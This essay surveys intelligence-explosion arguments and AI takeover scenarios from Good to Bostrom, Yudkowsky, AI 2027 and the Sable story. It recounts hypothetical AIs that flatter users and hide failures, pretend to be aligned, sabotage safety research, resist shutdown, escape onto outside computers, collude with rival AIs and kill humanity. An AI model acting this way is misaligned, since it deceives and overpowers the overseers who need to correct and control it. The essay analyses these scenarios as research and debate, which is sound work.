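# Recursive self-improvement and AI takeover: the scenarios of Bostrom and Yudkowsky

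## Where the idea came from and what it claims

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build the next ones. An intelligence explosion is a period when this process sharply accelerates AI progress. Since the 1960s, a few mathematicians, novelists and philosophers have argued that such an explosion could produce superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all important cognitive work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran a research institute at Oxford for many years, made the most pessimistic version of the argument famous. They argued that the change could happen quickly, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could take control of most of the world's resources.

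### Good's argument and its hidden step

The worry that machines might take control is older than the idea of recursive self-improvement. Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas; Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, sketched the idea of recursive self-improvement in 1959. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave it the form that writers still quote.

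I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good welcomed the prospect. He wrote in the first sentence of his paper that humanity's survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. He expected it to come from a better understanding of the human brain.

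His "unquestionably" covers a step that his short argument does not support. A machine that designs better than its makers can build a better machine, but it does not follow that the second machine will improve on itself by as much again. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. Chalmers gives an example in which the thesis fails and a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, halving each time. Every machine still builds a better one, without end, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting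 point.

The steps must also come quickly. Forty-nine generations would take almost five centuries at ten years each, but about four years at a month each. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one full turn of the loop the generation time. Yudkowsky explored the extreme case in a 1996 essay, which Chalmers quotes. In it, computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs of human ability do the work, their first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year, because they now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The infinite series of doublings adds up to four years, so speed goes to infinity in finite time. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, though he sees no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. He also distinguishes this "speed explosion" from Good's idea, since machines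 could in principle become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse.

Yudkowsky reopened the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that the outcome depends on the returns to reinvested thinking, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses its improved abilities to improve itself again. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on how many new neutrons each neutron led to on average. Below one, the reaction levelled off, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down. Yudkowsky offered the reactor as a simple case of the same question, not as evidence about AI. He sketched three possible outcomes for AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement contributes less than the next one requires, and life goes on mostly as before.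 In an "intelligence combustion", growth continues at a rate that gives people some chance to adapt. The third outcome, an intelligence explosion, requires high returns on short timescales.

### From Vinge to Bostrom

In 1958, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the term "singularity" in a 1983 magazine piece and popularized it in a 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

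In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress will include creating still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter timescale. He thought such intelligence could also come from routes besides AI, including computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had made his "last invention" claim conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell humans how to keep it under control. Vinge quoted this condition but did not believe it would be met. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also did not expect governments to stop the process, because every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic or military advantage, and a ban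 would only ensure that someone else got there first.

Writers have since used "singularity" to mean anything from rapid technological change in general to growth that literally reaches infinity, so "intelligence explosion" is the more exact name for Good's idea.

Yudkowsky turned the idea into an engineering proposal. In the mailing-list post *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. Such an AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use its new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to create new infrastructure, by which he meant nanotechnology. In the same post he said that he was certainly not worried about a seed AI becoming humanity's nemesis. Two years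 later, his book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) addressed how to prevent harm from AI. It warned that AIs might pass far beyond the human level very quickly by human standards, so safeguards that depend on an AI having limited intelligence would fail in the long run. Ord traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing from that year.

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI could progress faster than humans have, even though human progress has also compounded. Farming, science and computers all made further discoveries easier, but nobody could use those gains to get a bigger brain or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve its own intelligence.

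Academic philosophers had mostly left all this to internet forums and popular books until Chalmers recast it as premises and a conclusion that one could accept or deny. He used three grades. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" exceeds the most intelligent human, and "AI++" exceeds that person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His argument has this shape:

- There will be AI before long.
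- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a more cautious timeline than most enthusiasts give. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to prevent it.

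Chalmers supported the first premise by appealing to the brain, which appears to be a machine that people could in principle copy, and to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on what he called an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. The third premise is Good's argument with the proportionality thesis made explicit. Chalmers listed ways in which the thesis might fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. He also pointed out that the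 thesis only needs to hold for one suitable class of systems, and for enough steps to reach AI++.

He then showed that the argument can do without the word "intelligence", which many researchers distrust. It requires only an ability such that systems with more of it are better at making systems with more of it. Programming might be one. Other abilities increase with it only to the extent that they depend on it or correlate with it. Chalmers named doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world among the abilities people care about, and held that whether each is connected to the first ability in this way is a substantive question. The article drew 26 contributions to a symposium, and Chalmers (2012) replied to them in *The singularity*.

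*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) brought the argument to a much wider public and shifted the focus from whether an intelligence explosion would happen to whether humans could survive one. The book begins by arguing that humans dominate the planet because of a few distinctive capabilities of the human brain, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Machines that surpassed humans in general intelligence might have the same power over humanity. Humans do have one advantage that gorillas lacked, because they move first and set the initial conditions of the seed AI.

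### How a present-day model is made

Today's AI systems did not exist when Good, Vinge and the early Yudkowsky wrote, and they differ from the machines those writers imagined. A current AI model is a very large mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with random weights rather than setting them by hand, then feed in enormous quantities of text and code. At each point the model predicts the next fragment, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. Repeating this over trillions of fragments occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers also need this computing power, usually called compute, to run the finished model and to carry out research experiments.

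The resulting model continues text fluently but is not yet very good at carrying out tasks. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the variant behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics. In this variant, a program checks the answer automatically. If the code passes its tests or the sum is correct, training reinforces the text that led to that answer.

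Finally, the model can act as an agent when software connects it to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the task ends.

Much of the work of making a successor consists of text and code too, so a model can take on parts of it:

- **Writing code.** Training a model takes a great deal of ordinary software, and AI companies already use their models to help write it.
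- **Running experiments.** An agent can start a small training run, read the result, change a setting and try again.
- **Producing training data.** A model can write practice problems, worked solutions and marks for other models' answers. In reinforcement learning its own successful attempts already serve as material.
- **Proposing methods.** Ord cites a project of 2016 that used AI to find better algorithms for adjusting a network's weights, and one of 2022 that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic that fills most of a training run.

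Ord describes the examples to date as minor and partial automation. He still counts them as recursive self-improvement, because he uses the term for everything from cases where humans do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, whether the loop quickly fizzles out or explodes. This definition is much looser than the 1999 idea of a seed AI, which edits its own source code. A present-day model's abilities are stored in weights produced by training, and it contributes to the next system mainly by helping people train that system. A round of improvement can therefore require chips, electricity and time as well as thought.

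### The chain of assumptions

An intelligence explosion is not yet a takeover. Yudkowsky himself wrote that whether an AI's rise to great power would be good or bad depends strictly on its goals. Other parts of the argument have to supply the rest. Ord notes that faster self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's 2001 book, located the danger in competition for the scarce resources on which human survival depends, and dismissed resentful robots as science fiction. Put in order, the assumptions are these:

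1. AI systems can do AI research, including the parts that human researchers now do.
2. The returns do not fade too soon, so that each improvement leads to another that is large enough and quick enough to keep progress accelerating.
3. Bottlenecks outside the AI's own thinking, such as scarce chips or slow experiments, do not stop the loop.
4. One system or project gains a decisive lead over all others.
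5. That system pursues goals its makers did not intend.
6. Those goals call for resources on a scale that brings the system into conflict with people.
7. The system has the means to take those resources against human resistance.

Fading returns and bottlenecks are easy to confuse. Returns fade when good ideas become harder to find, so that even a much better researcher gains less from each attempt. A bottleneck is something that better ideas cannot speed up, like the months it takes to build a chip factory. Good's intelligence explosion depends on only the first three assumptions, while the takeover that Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe depends on all seven. One can therefore accept the explosion and still expect many rival projects to share in it, or expect the resulting systems to do as their makers ask.

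## How Yudkowsky and Bostrom tell the takeover story

Yudkowsky and Bostrom have each combined the seven assumptions into a story that begins with a system in a laboratory and ends with that system in control of the planet. Yudkowsky told a short version in 2008 and, with a co-author, a much longer one in 2025. Bostrom published his in 2014. A group of forecasters wrote the most detailed version, also in 2025, and set it in a lightly fictionalised AI industry. The four stories differ most over the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

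### A week to build the first machines

Yudkowsky (2008) told the first version in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. In it, a single AI has just become far more capable than its makers, and it starts with an internet connection and plenty of time to think. Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine a mind that runs a million times faster than a human brain and so does a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Such a mind would see human hands and the laboratories they operate as barely moving, so it would first need a way to act on the physical world at its own speed.

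Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could use molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery built with control over individual molecules. In his story, the AI learns to design molecules for particular jobs. It then arranges over the internet for people to build a crude molecular machine it has designed, and they need not know what they are making. That machine helps build a better one, and so on, until the AI has its own manufacturing equipment and no longer depends on anybody. Yudkowsky guessed that the physical part might take about a week. Nobody in the story resists, because a week is too short for anyone to understand what is happening.

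He offered this as one route that a human had managed to think of. His argument requires only that some quick path leads from thought to physical power, and that a mind much better than ours at looking for such paths would find one. He put more weight on the jump in intelligence that comes first. He wrote that he tended to assume arbitrarily large jumps for three reasons: it is the cautious assumption when planning for safety, it discourages people from building AI they do not understand, and he thought large jumps were likely. Only the third reason is a forecast; the first two are reasons to plan for a large jump even if it is fairly improbable.

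Yudkowsky also thought that the slow pace of AI research in 2008 did not show how fast a finished AI would develop. He expected many readers to assume that it would develop slowly too, which he thought was like judging the speed of a nuclear reaction by how fast physicists publish papers.

### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom retold Yudkowsky's scenario in a box in chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, next to a more general sequence of his own. He divided that sequence into four phases and gave no dates.

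In the first phase of Bostrom's scenario, pre-criticality, researchers build a seed AI. At first its programmers do most of the work of improving it, but the AI takes over more of that work as it becomes more capable. The second phase, recursive self-improvement, begins when the AI is better at designing AI than the programmers are. The AI then does most of the work of improving itself, and Bostrom assumes a fast takeoff. By the end of this phase, the AI is strongly superintelligent and better at strategy, persuasion and hacking than the rest of civilisation combined.

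Next, in the covert preparation phase, the AI works out a long-term plan. Bostrom adds that the plan will not be so poor that present-day humans can already see how it would fail, which rules out the plots of many films. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes an AI that pretends to be nice and escapes human control if it has to. A system on an isolated computer might persuade its keepers to connect it to the internet, or hack its way out. Once connected, it could get money, computing power and human helpers, and perhaps take over robotic equipment.

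Overt implementation starts when the AI is strong enough that secrecy no longer helps. The AI might begin with an attack to remove all possible opposition. Or it might ignore people and start building, and they would die because its factories and power plants had destroyed their habitat.

Bostrom told readers not to dwell on these details. He wrote that nobody can know them and that he meant them purely as illustration, since a superintelligence could probably think of a better plan than any human. The phases matter more to his argument. They imply that people have their best chance of controlling the system early, while it still needs them, and that good behaviour during the third phase would be poor evidence of how the system would behave later.

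### A company that automates its own research

Neither story gives much detail about engineering or about what a company's staff would be doing while their AI improved itself. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) adds that detail in a month-by-month scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

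The story centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. DeepCent, also fictional, leads the Chinese effort. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, because automating more of its own research lets it move faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier allows for the time that experiments take but excludes growth in compute, which they say supplies about half of all AI progress and continues at its normal rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes total progress only about five times faster than usual.

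| Model | Date in the story | Progress multiplier | What humans still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5, later 2 | Split the work into small tasks and supervise closely |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 | Each researcher manages a team of AIs |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4, then 10 in June and 25 in August | Help decide which research is worth doing |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | About 50 | Barely follow what is going on |

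Each generation helps OpenBrain train the next, starting with Agent-1. Agent-2 trains largely on synthetic data that the company filters for quality, and its training never really finishes, because each day's version learns from material that the previous day's version generated. Thousands of copies of Agent-2 then work on research, and two breakthroughs lead to Agent-3. The first lets the model reason in long lists of numbers, which carry far more information from one step to the next than words do but which people cannot read. The second is a two-step training cycle. The company first uses a lot of computing power to get better answers out of the current model, by letting it think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best results. It then trains a new model to reach those answers quickly and with less computation, and the next round starts from that model.

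Kokotajlo and colleagues include bottlenecks in their story. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which they equate to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. This makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because coding is just one part of research. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think roughly 50 times faster than people, but a shortage of compute for experiments limits the speedup in algorithmic progress to about 50 times. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the first AI that could do all the company's coding.

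Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February. From then on DeepCent is never far behind, which affects every later decision at OpenBrain. Meanwhile the models' goals drift from the written specification OpenBrain is trying to teach them. Training rewards success at difficult tasks, but outside a narrow area it cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that look honest. Agent-3 flatters its users and hides failures. Agent-4 goes further and works against the company. Its complex mix of drives amounts to continuing its research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. It plans to build a successor loyal to Agent-4.

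OpenBrain's own checks turn up evidence against Agent-4, though no single result is conclusive. When Agent-3 tests copies of Agent-4 with random noise added, the copies do better at some safety research, as though Agent-4 had been spending effort on sabotaging it. Probes of the model's internal workings also pick up a suspicious number of thoughts about deception and takeover. In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government representatives has to vote on whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind. The story has a separate ending for each outcome of the vote.

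Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, as the one they found most plausible. In it, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and Agent-4 designs Agent-5 with one aim, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gives superb advice, and within months senior officials can hardly work without it. It never breaks out of its data centre. The group deliberately gave Agent-5 no power to hypnotise people, and thinks the story would still be plausible if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have regained control.

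In 2028 the United States and China, each on the advice of its own AI, set up special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace agreement that replaces both AIs with Consensus-1, a successor the AIs designed together. The public believes Consensus-1 will serve everyone, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals. In mid-2030 people are in the way of its expansion, and it kills almost all of them with engineered diseases.

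In Kokotajlo and colleagues' slowdown ending, the committee votes the other way, also by 6–4. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate. Investigators then question the copies separately, and the copies contradict each other about past research, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English but accelerates research only 20-fold, compared with the 70-fold Agent-4 could manage by then. To protect its lead, the government has the trailing American companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%.

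By April 2028 the company has Safer-4, a superintelligence that appears to do what its makers want. The safety team cannot be sure of this, because AIs wrote most of the tests. DeepCent's AI, whose goals differ from its makers', secretly betrays China in return for a share of the resources in space. Peace, great wealth and a world government under American control follow. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials holds the real power. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised the scenario in 2026, describe its possible outcomes as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

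*AI 2027* is the only one of the four stories that could be called a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for "predictive accuracy", but called the scenario one of many possible futures. They considered the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. They thought events in 2027 could plausibly move up to five times faster or slower than the scenario describes. They chose 2027 as the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. In a footnote, they add that they hope none of it happens. The sequel from the AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is presented as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

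### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). The middle part of the book is a story about a company called Galvanic and its new reasoning model, Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, performs better the more chips it runs on, and reasons in raw numbers instead of English.

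Before releasing Sable, Galvanic runs it on a large set of mathematical problems. While working on them, Sable concludes that it could get more of what it wants if it had more resources and if Galvanic could not alter it. The company cannot read Sable's reasoning and sees only a model doing mathematics.

Sable then expands over a long period in which it is dangerous but not yet superintelligent. It copies itself onto computers that Galvanic does not control, acquires money and more computing power, and finds people to act for it in the physical world. Later it causes a pandemic that comes in several waves. The survivors depend on AI more than ever, for medicine and for work that the dead used to do, so they build more of the machines that Sable needs. In the last chapter of the story, Sable becomes superintelligent, and its technology approaches the limits of what physics allows. It uses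 the Earth's matter for its own purposes, and humanity dies out.

The story's AI, Sable, relies partly on systems that do not exist yet. AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video and listed its changes to the plot in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many of the changes brought Sable closer to current AI. AI in Context judged that the most powerful models of the day lacked several of Sable's abilities, such as reasoning in numbers, but could plausibly gain them within a few years.

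Yudkowsky and Soares explain their choices in online notes to the book. *Resources for Part II* says that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Each choice may look plausible by itself, but they warn against becoming fixated on any one narrative. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* they call the particular technologies speculative, but find it easier to predict that a superintelligence would operate close to the physical limits. They are more confident about the outcome than about how it would come about, much as Yudkowsky was in his 2008 chapter.

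They also made the middle of the story slower than it needed to be. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, taking the plot straight from its opening to superintelligence. They consider this "entirely plausible" but left it out because readers would have found it harder to believe. The slower takeover is easier to follow and may be more persuasive, but the two writers don't think it best reflects how abruptly things can happen.

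In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Galvanic's carelessness in places matches how AI companies behave. They think a more careful company would not have avoided the disaster, because greater care would only postpone the escape until the AI was even more capable.

### Where the stories differ

| | Starting system | Speed | Projects | Do humans notice? | How it gets resources |
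|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One AI after a sharp jump in intelligence | About a week to physical power | One | No, there is no time | Builds its own molecular machinery |
| Bostrom, 2014 | A seed AI that its programmers help to improve | Fast takeoff, no dates given | One in this scenario | Not until it acts openly | Persuasion, hacking and money, then force |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A company's coding and research model | Nine months to superintelligence, takeover in 2030 | Two leaders and several followers | Yes, and they argue about it | Advice and lobbying, then robot factories, then engineered diseases |
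| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2025 | A new reasoning model | A long expansion, then a jump | One AI at Sable's level | Not in time | Money, computing power, human helpers and a pandemic |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how certain the jump is. Bostrom sorts takeoffs into fast ones, lasting minutes to days, moderate ones, lasting months or years, and slow ones, lasting decades or more. He thinks a slow takeoff is the least likely, based on an equation for the rate of improvement that weighs the effort put into a system against its resistance to improvement. But a slower takeoff would, he argues, make it more likely that several projects reach superintelligence at about the same time, and he spends a chapter on what a world of many powerful AIs might be like. He also examines routes to superintelligence that involve no seed AI, such as copying a human brain into a computer.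 Another of his chapters is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", while Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky expects the jump to be sharp, and local in the sense that a single project improves its AI faster than the rest of the world can copy, buy or steal the advances. He pictures little visible change before the AI crosses a threshold and enormous change afterwards. The argument in the 2008 chapter depends mostly on this idea, because an AI that needed ten years to outgrow its makers would have to deal with rivals and regulators, and a one-week plan for gaining physical power would no longer decide the outcome.

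*AI 2027* describes a slower takeoff, lasting nine months, which would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. People have time to discover that Agent-4 is working against them, hold meetings about it and vote, so the story needs a reason for them to continue anyway. That reason is the race with China, and the committee's choice would be much easier if DeepCent were two years behind. The disaster in the race ending therefore depends on politics, unlike the 2008 disaster, and a reader who thinks governments would behave more sensibly can reject that ending.

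Bostrom puts the intelligence explosion before the deception, so the AI is already far better at hiding things than people are at finding them by the time it has anything to hide. In the two stories from 2025, the deception starts earlier, with systems that are very capable in some respects but can still make mistakes. Agent-4 is caught, and Sable spends a long time at a level where people could in principle have stopped it. People have a better chance of detecting deception in these versions, and testing could reveal some of what they describe before any system is superintelligent.

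Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a gradual path would be safe. *Why did you pick this setup?* describes one of the other plots they considered, in which AI spreads slowly through the economy without a breakthrough. People find workarounds whenever it pursues something they did not ask for, mostly without serious harm, until an ordinary Tuesday when the world's AIs, acting together, could push humanity aside if they tried. The plot ends the same way, but instead of requiring one project's system to pull far ahead of the others, it assumes that many AIs would act together against people.

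## The mathematics of self-improvement

The takeover stories differ most over how quickly an AI would surpass its makers. That depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible and how long each round takes. Several writers have put these quantities into equations. The equations show what would have to be true for an intelligence explosion to happen, and how much the outcome can depend on small differences in the numbers. They can't settle whether one will happen, because nobody knows the right numbers for a future AI.

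### The reactor and the fossil record

Yudkowsky calls the gain from each round of self-improvement the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI could reinvest its thinking in more computing power, faster processing or better algorithms.

Fermi's reactor, Yudkowsky's illustration of the idea, also shows why timing matters. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerged late, from the slow breakdown of the products of earlier fissions. Without them, each neutron would have led to only 0.9946 new ones, and the reaction would have died away. If the immediate neutrons alone had been enough to reach 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, leaving Fermi no time to respond.

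Yudkowsky expects the dangerous kind of AI to resemble the faster reactor. It would improve itself through quick steps, such as rewriting its software or renting existing computers, rather than waiting years for new chip factories. Quick steps have a large advantage because their gains compound. He compares an investment that grows a hundredfold in a year with one that gains 0.1% every hour. If the hourly gain continued, the second investment would grow more than 6,000-fold over the same year.

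A simple argument for expecting a fizzle instead is that, on many computing problems, a program needs exponentially more computing power to improve its performance in equal steps. An AI that put ten times as much thinking into improving itself would then gain only one more step, and using that gain to improve itself further would add very little. Yudkowsky looked for evidence against this argument in how natural selection improved the human brain.

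Yudkowsky first notes that evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each gain in intelligence had been far harder than the last, the second stage should have taken much longer than the first. He admits that these three examples are weak evidence, since someone else could pick three others. He relies more on the overall record of brain sizes, in which he sees steady or slightly accelerating growth.

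His argument about energy is better. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, brains would have shrunk to save energy. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so improvements in how the brain worked must have made it worthwhile to use energy on a larger one. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people sometimes buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

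Genetics supplies another limit. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 500,000 this takes about 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller advantages usually disappear. If the benefit of each improvement to the brain had collapsed over time, evolution would have mostly stopped improving it.

Yudkowsky then considers a system that improves itself. Natural selection applied fairly steady pressure to the brain from outside and produced fairly steady gains. An AI that works on itself applies more pressure as it gets smarter, so the same difficulty curve should give it accelerating gains. He concludes that a self-improving AI without outside help will either get stuck or improve explosively, with little room in between. Current AI research fits neither case because people supply much of the help,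 and his argument applies less to a long period in which humans and AIs share the work.

#### Brains or culture

Critics reply that human success depended less on individual brainpower than this argument requires. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that people owe their success mainly to learning from one another, which lets each generation build on tools and knowledge that no individual could invent in a lifetime. Their examples concern humans rather than AI, but they bear directly on what a clever brain can do alone.

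Sir John Franklin's expedition of 1845 was the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration. Ice trapped its ships at King William Island, where Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years, and everyone died, mostly from starvation and scurvy. The sailors were as intelligent as the Inuit and had two years to work out how to live there. Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island, learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived with his whole crew. Boyd and colleagues also describe the Polar Inuit of Greenland, who lost many of their older members to an epidemic in the 1820s. For about forty years the survivors had no kayaks or bows. They remembered having these tools but could not work out how to make them until visitors from Baffin Island taught them.

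If accumulated knowledge explains most of the gap in ability between chimpanzees and people, that gap is a poor measure of the returns to a better brain. The economist Robin Hanson, a long-standing critic of Yudkowsky's scenario, says in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that he reads the research as showing that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear change in its architecture.

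Yudkowsky had considered this objection under the name of one-time gains. Learning to pass on knowledge may have been a threshold that a species crosses only once, in which case an AI could not gain as much by crossing it again. He accepts that humans crossed such thresholds, but he doubts that such a young species has already made most of the gains they allow. Speech and writing did not exhaust the gains from communication, since the printing press added more. People still take years to teach a skill that one AI could copy to another.

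His answer is somewhat persuasive for present-day models. They train on human writing, so they start with a large part of human culture and cannot gain it a second time. But thousands of copies can share what one of them learns in a way no human team can. Estimating how much that sharing helps requires evidence about AI, which the fossil record cannot provide.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objects to a different part of the comparison. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument that evolution was not primarily selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes could therefore have made them much better at all three, and the sudden human advance may have come when evolution began to select for abilities it had previously ignored. The wiki article *Changing selection pressures argument* explains that AI developers look for useful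 abilities from the start, which is a reason to expect AI to improve gradually, without a late jump like the human one. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, considers evolution a bad analogy for AI training because almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, so before culture only genes could carry information forward.

The fossil record counts against the most pessimistic view of returns, on which each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Evolution produced human intelligence with only a fourfold increase in brain size. But the fossil record is weak evidence about whether the next improvement to an AI will be easier or harder than the last, and an intelligence explosion depends on that.

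### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom expressed the problem in one line in chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines apply to making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. *Superintelligence 6*, the online reading group's notes on the chapter, treats the equation as true by definition, so any forecast of a fast, moderate or slow takeoff has to rest on claims about how the two terms will change.

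A few simple cases show how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose that an AI does all the work of improving itself, so optimization power rises in proportion to its intelligence, and that it starts out improving at 10% a year.

| As intelligence doubles, recalcitrance... | First three doublings take | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| doubles | 10, 20 and 40 years | Linear |
| stays constant | 6.9 years each | Exponential |
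| halves | 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years | Reaches infinity after 10 years |

With constant recalcitrance, the AI's growing ability is enough to produce exponential growth, but the doubling time stays the same, whether it is a week or a century. The percentage growth rate rises only if recalcitrance falls. In the last row, the doubling times add up to ten years, just as the steps in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay added up to four years.

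Bostrom thought optimization power would probably rise and recalcitrance would probably fall or stay low. An AI near the human level would attract more money and talent. Later it would reach what he called the crossover, where the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, each gain would increase the effort behind the next.

Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance were more speculative. Researchers might have everything in place except one last insight. A new AI might quickly read the whole internet and learn a great deal from it. Its owners might buy it far more hardware. He expected other routes to greater intelligence to be harder. Better diet and public health have steeply diminishing returns, and the enormous effort to improve organisations makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year.

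Katja Grace, who led the reading group, thought the case for a fast takeoff was weak. In *Superintelligence 6* and the discussion below it, she asks why a human-level AI would still have these easy gains available. If reading the internet makes an AI smarter, its developers will already have had earlier versions read it. If extra hardware is cheap and useful, they will already have bought it. Either gain might also be impossible to repeat. An AI could be one missing insight away from a large advance, but large advances seldom arrive that way, and one could say the same about almost any unfinished project.

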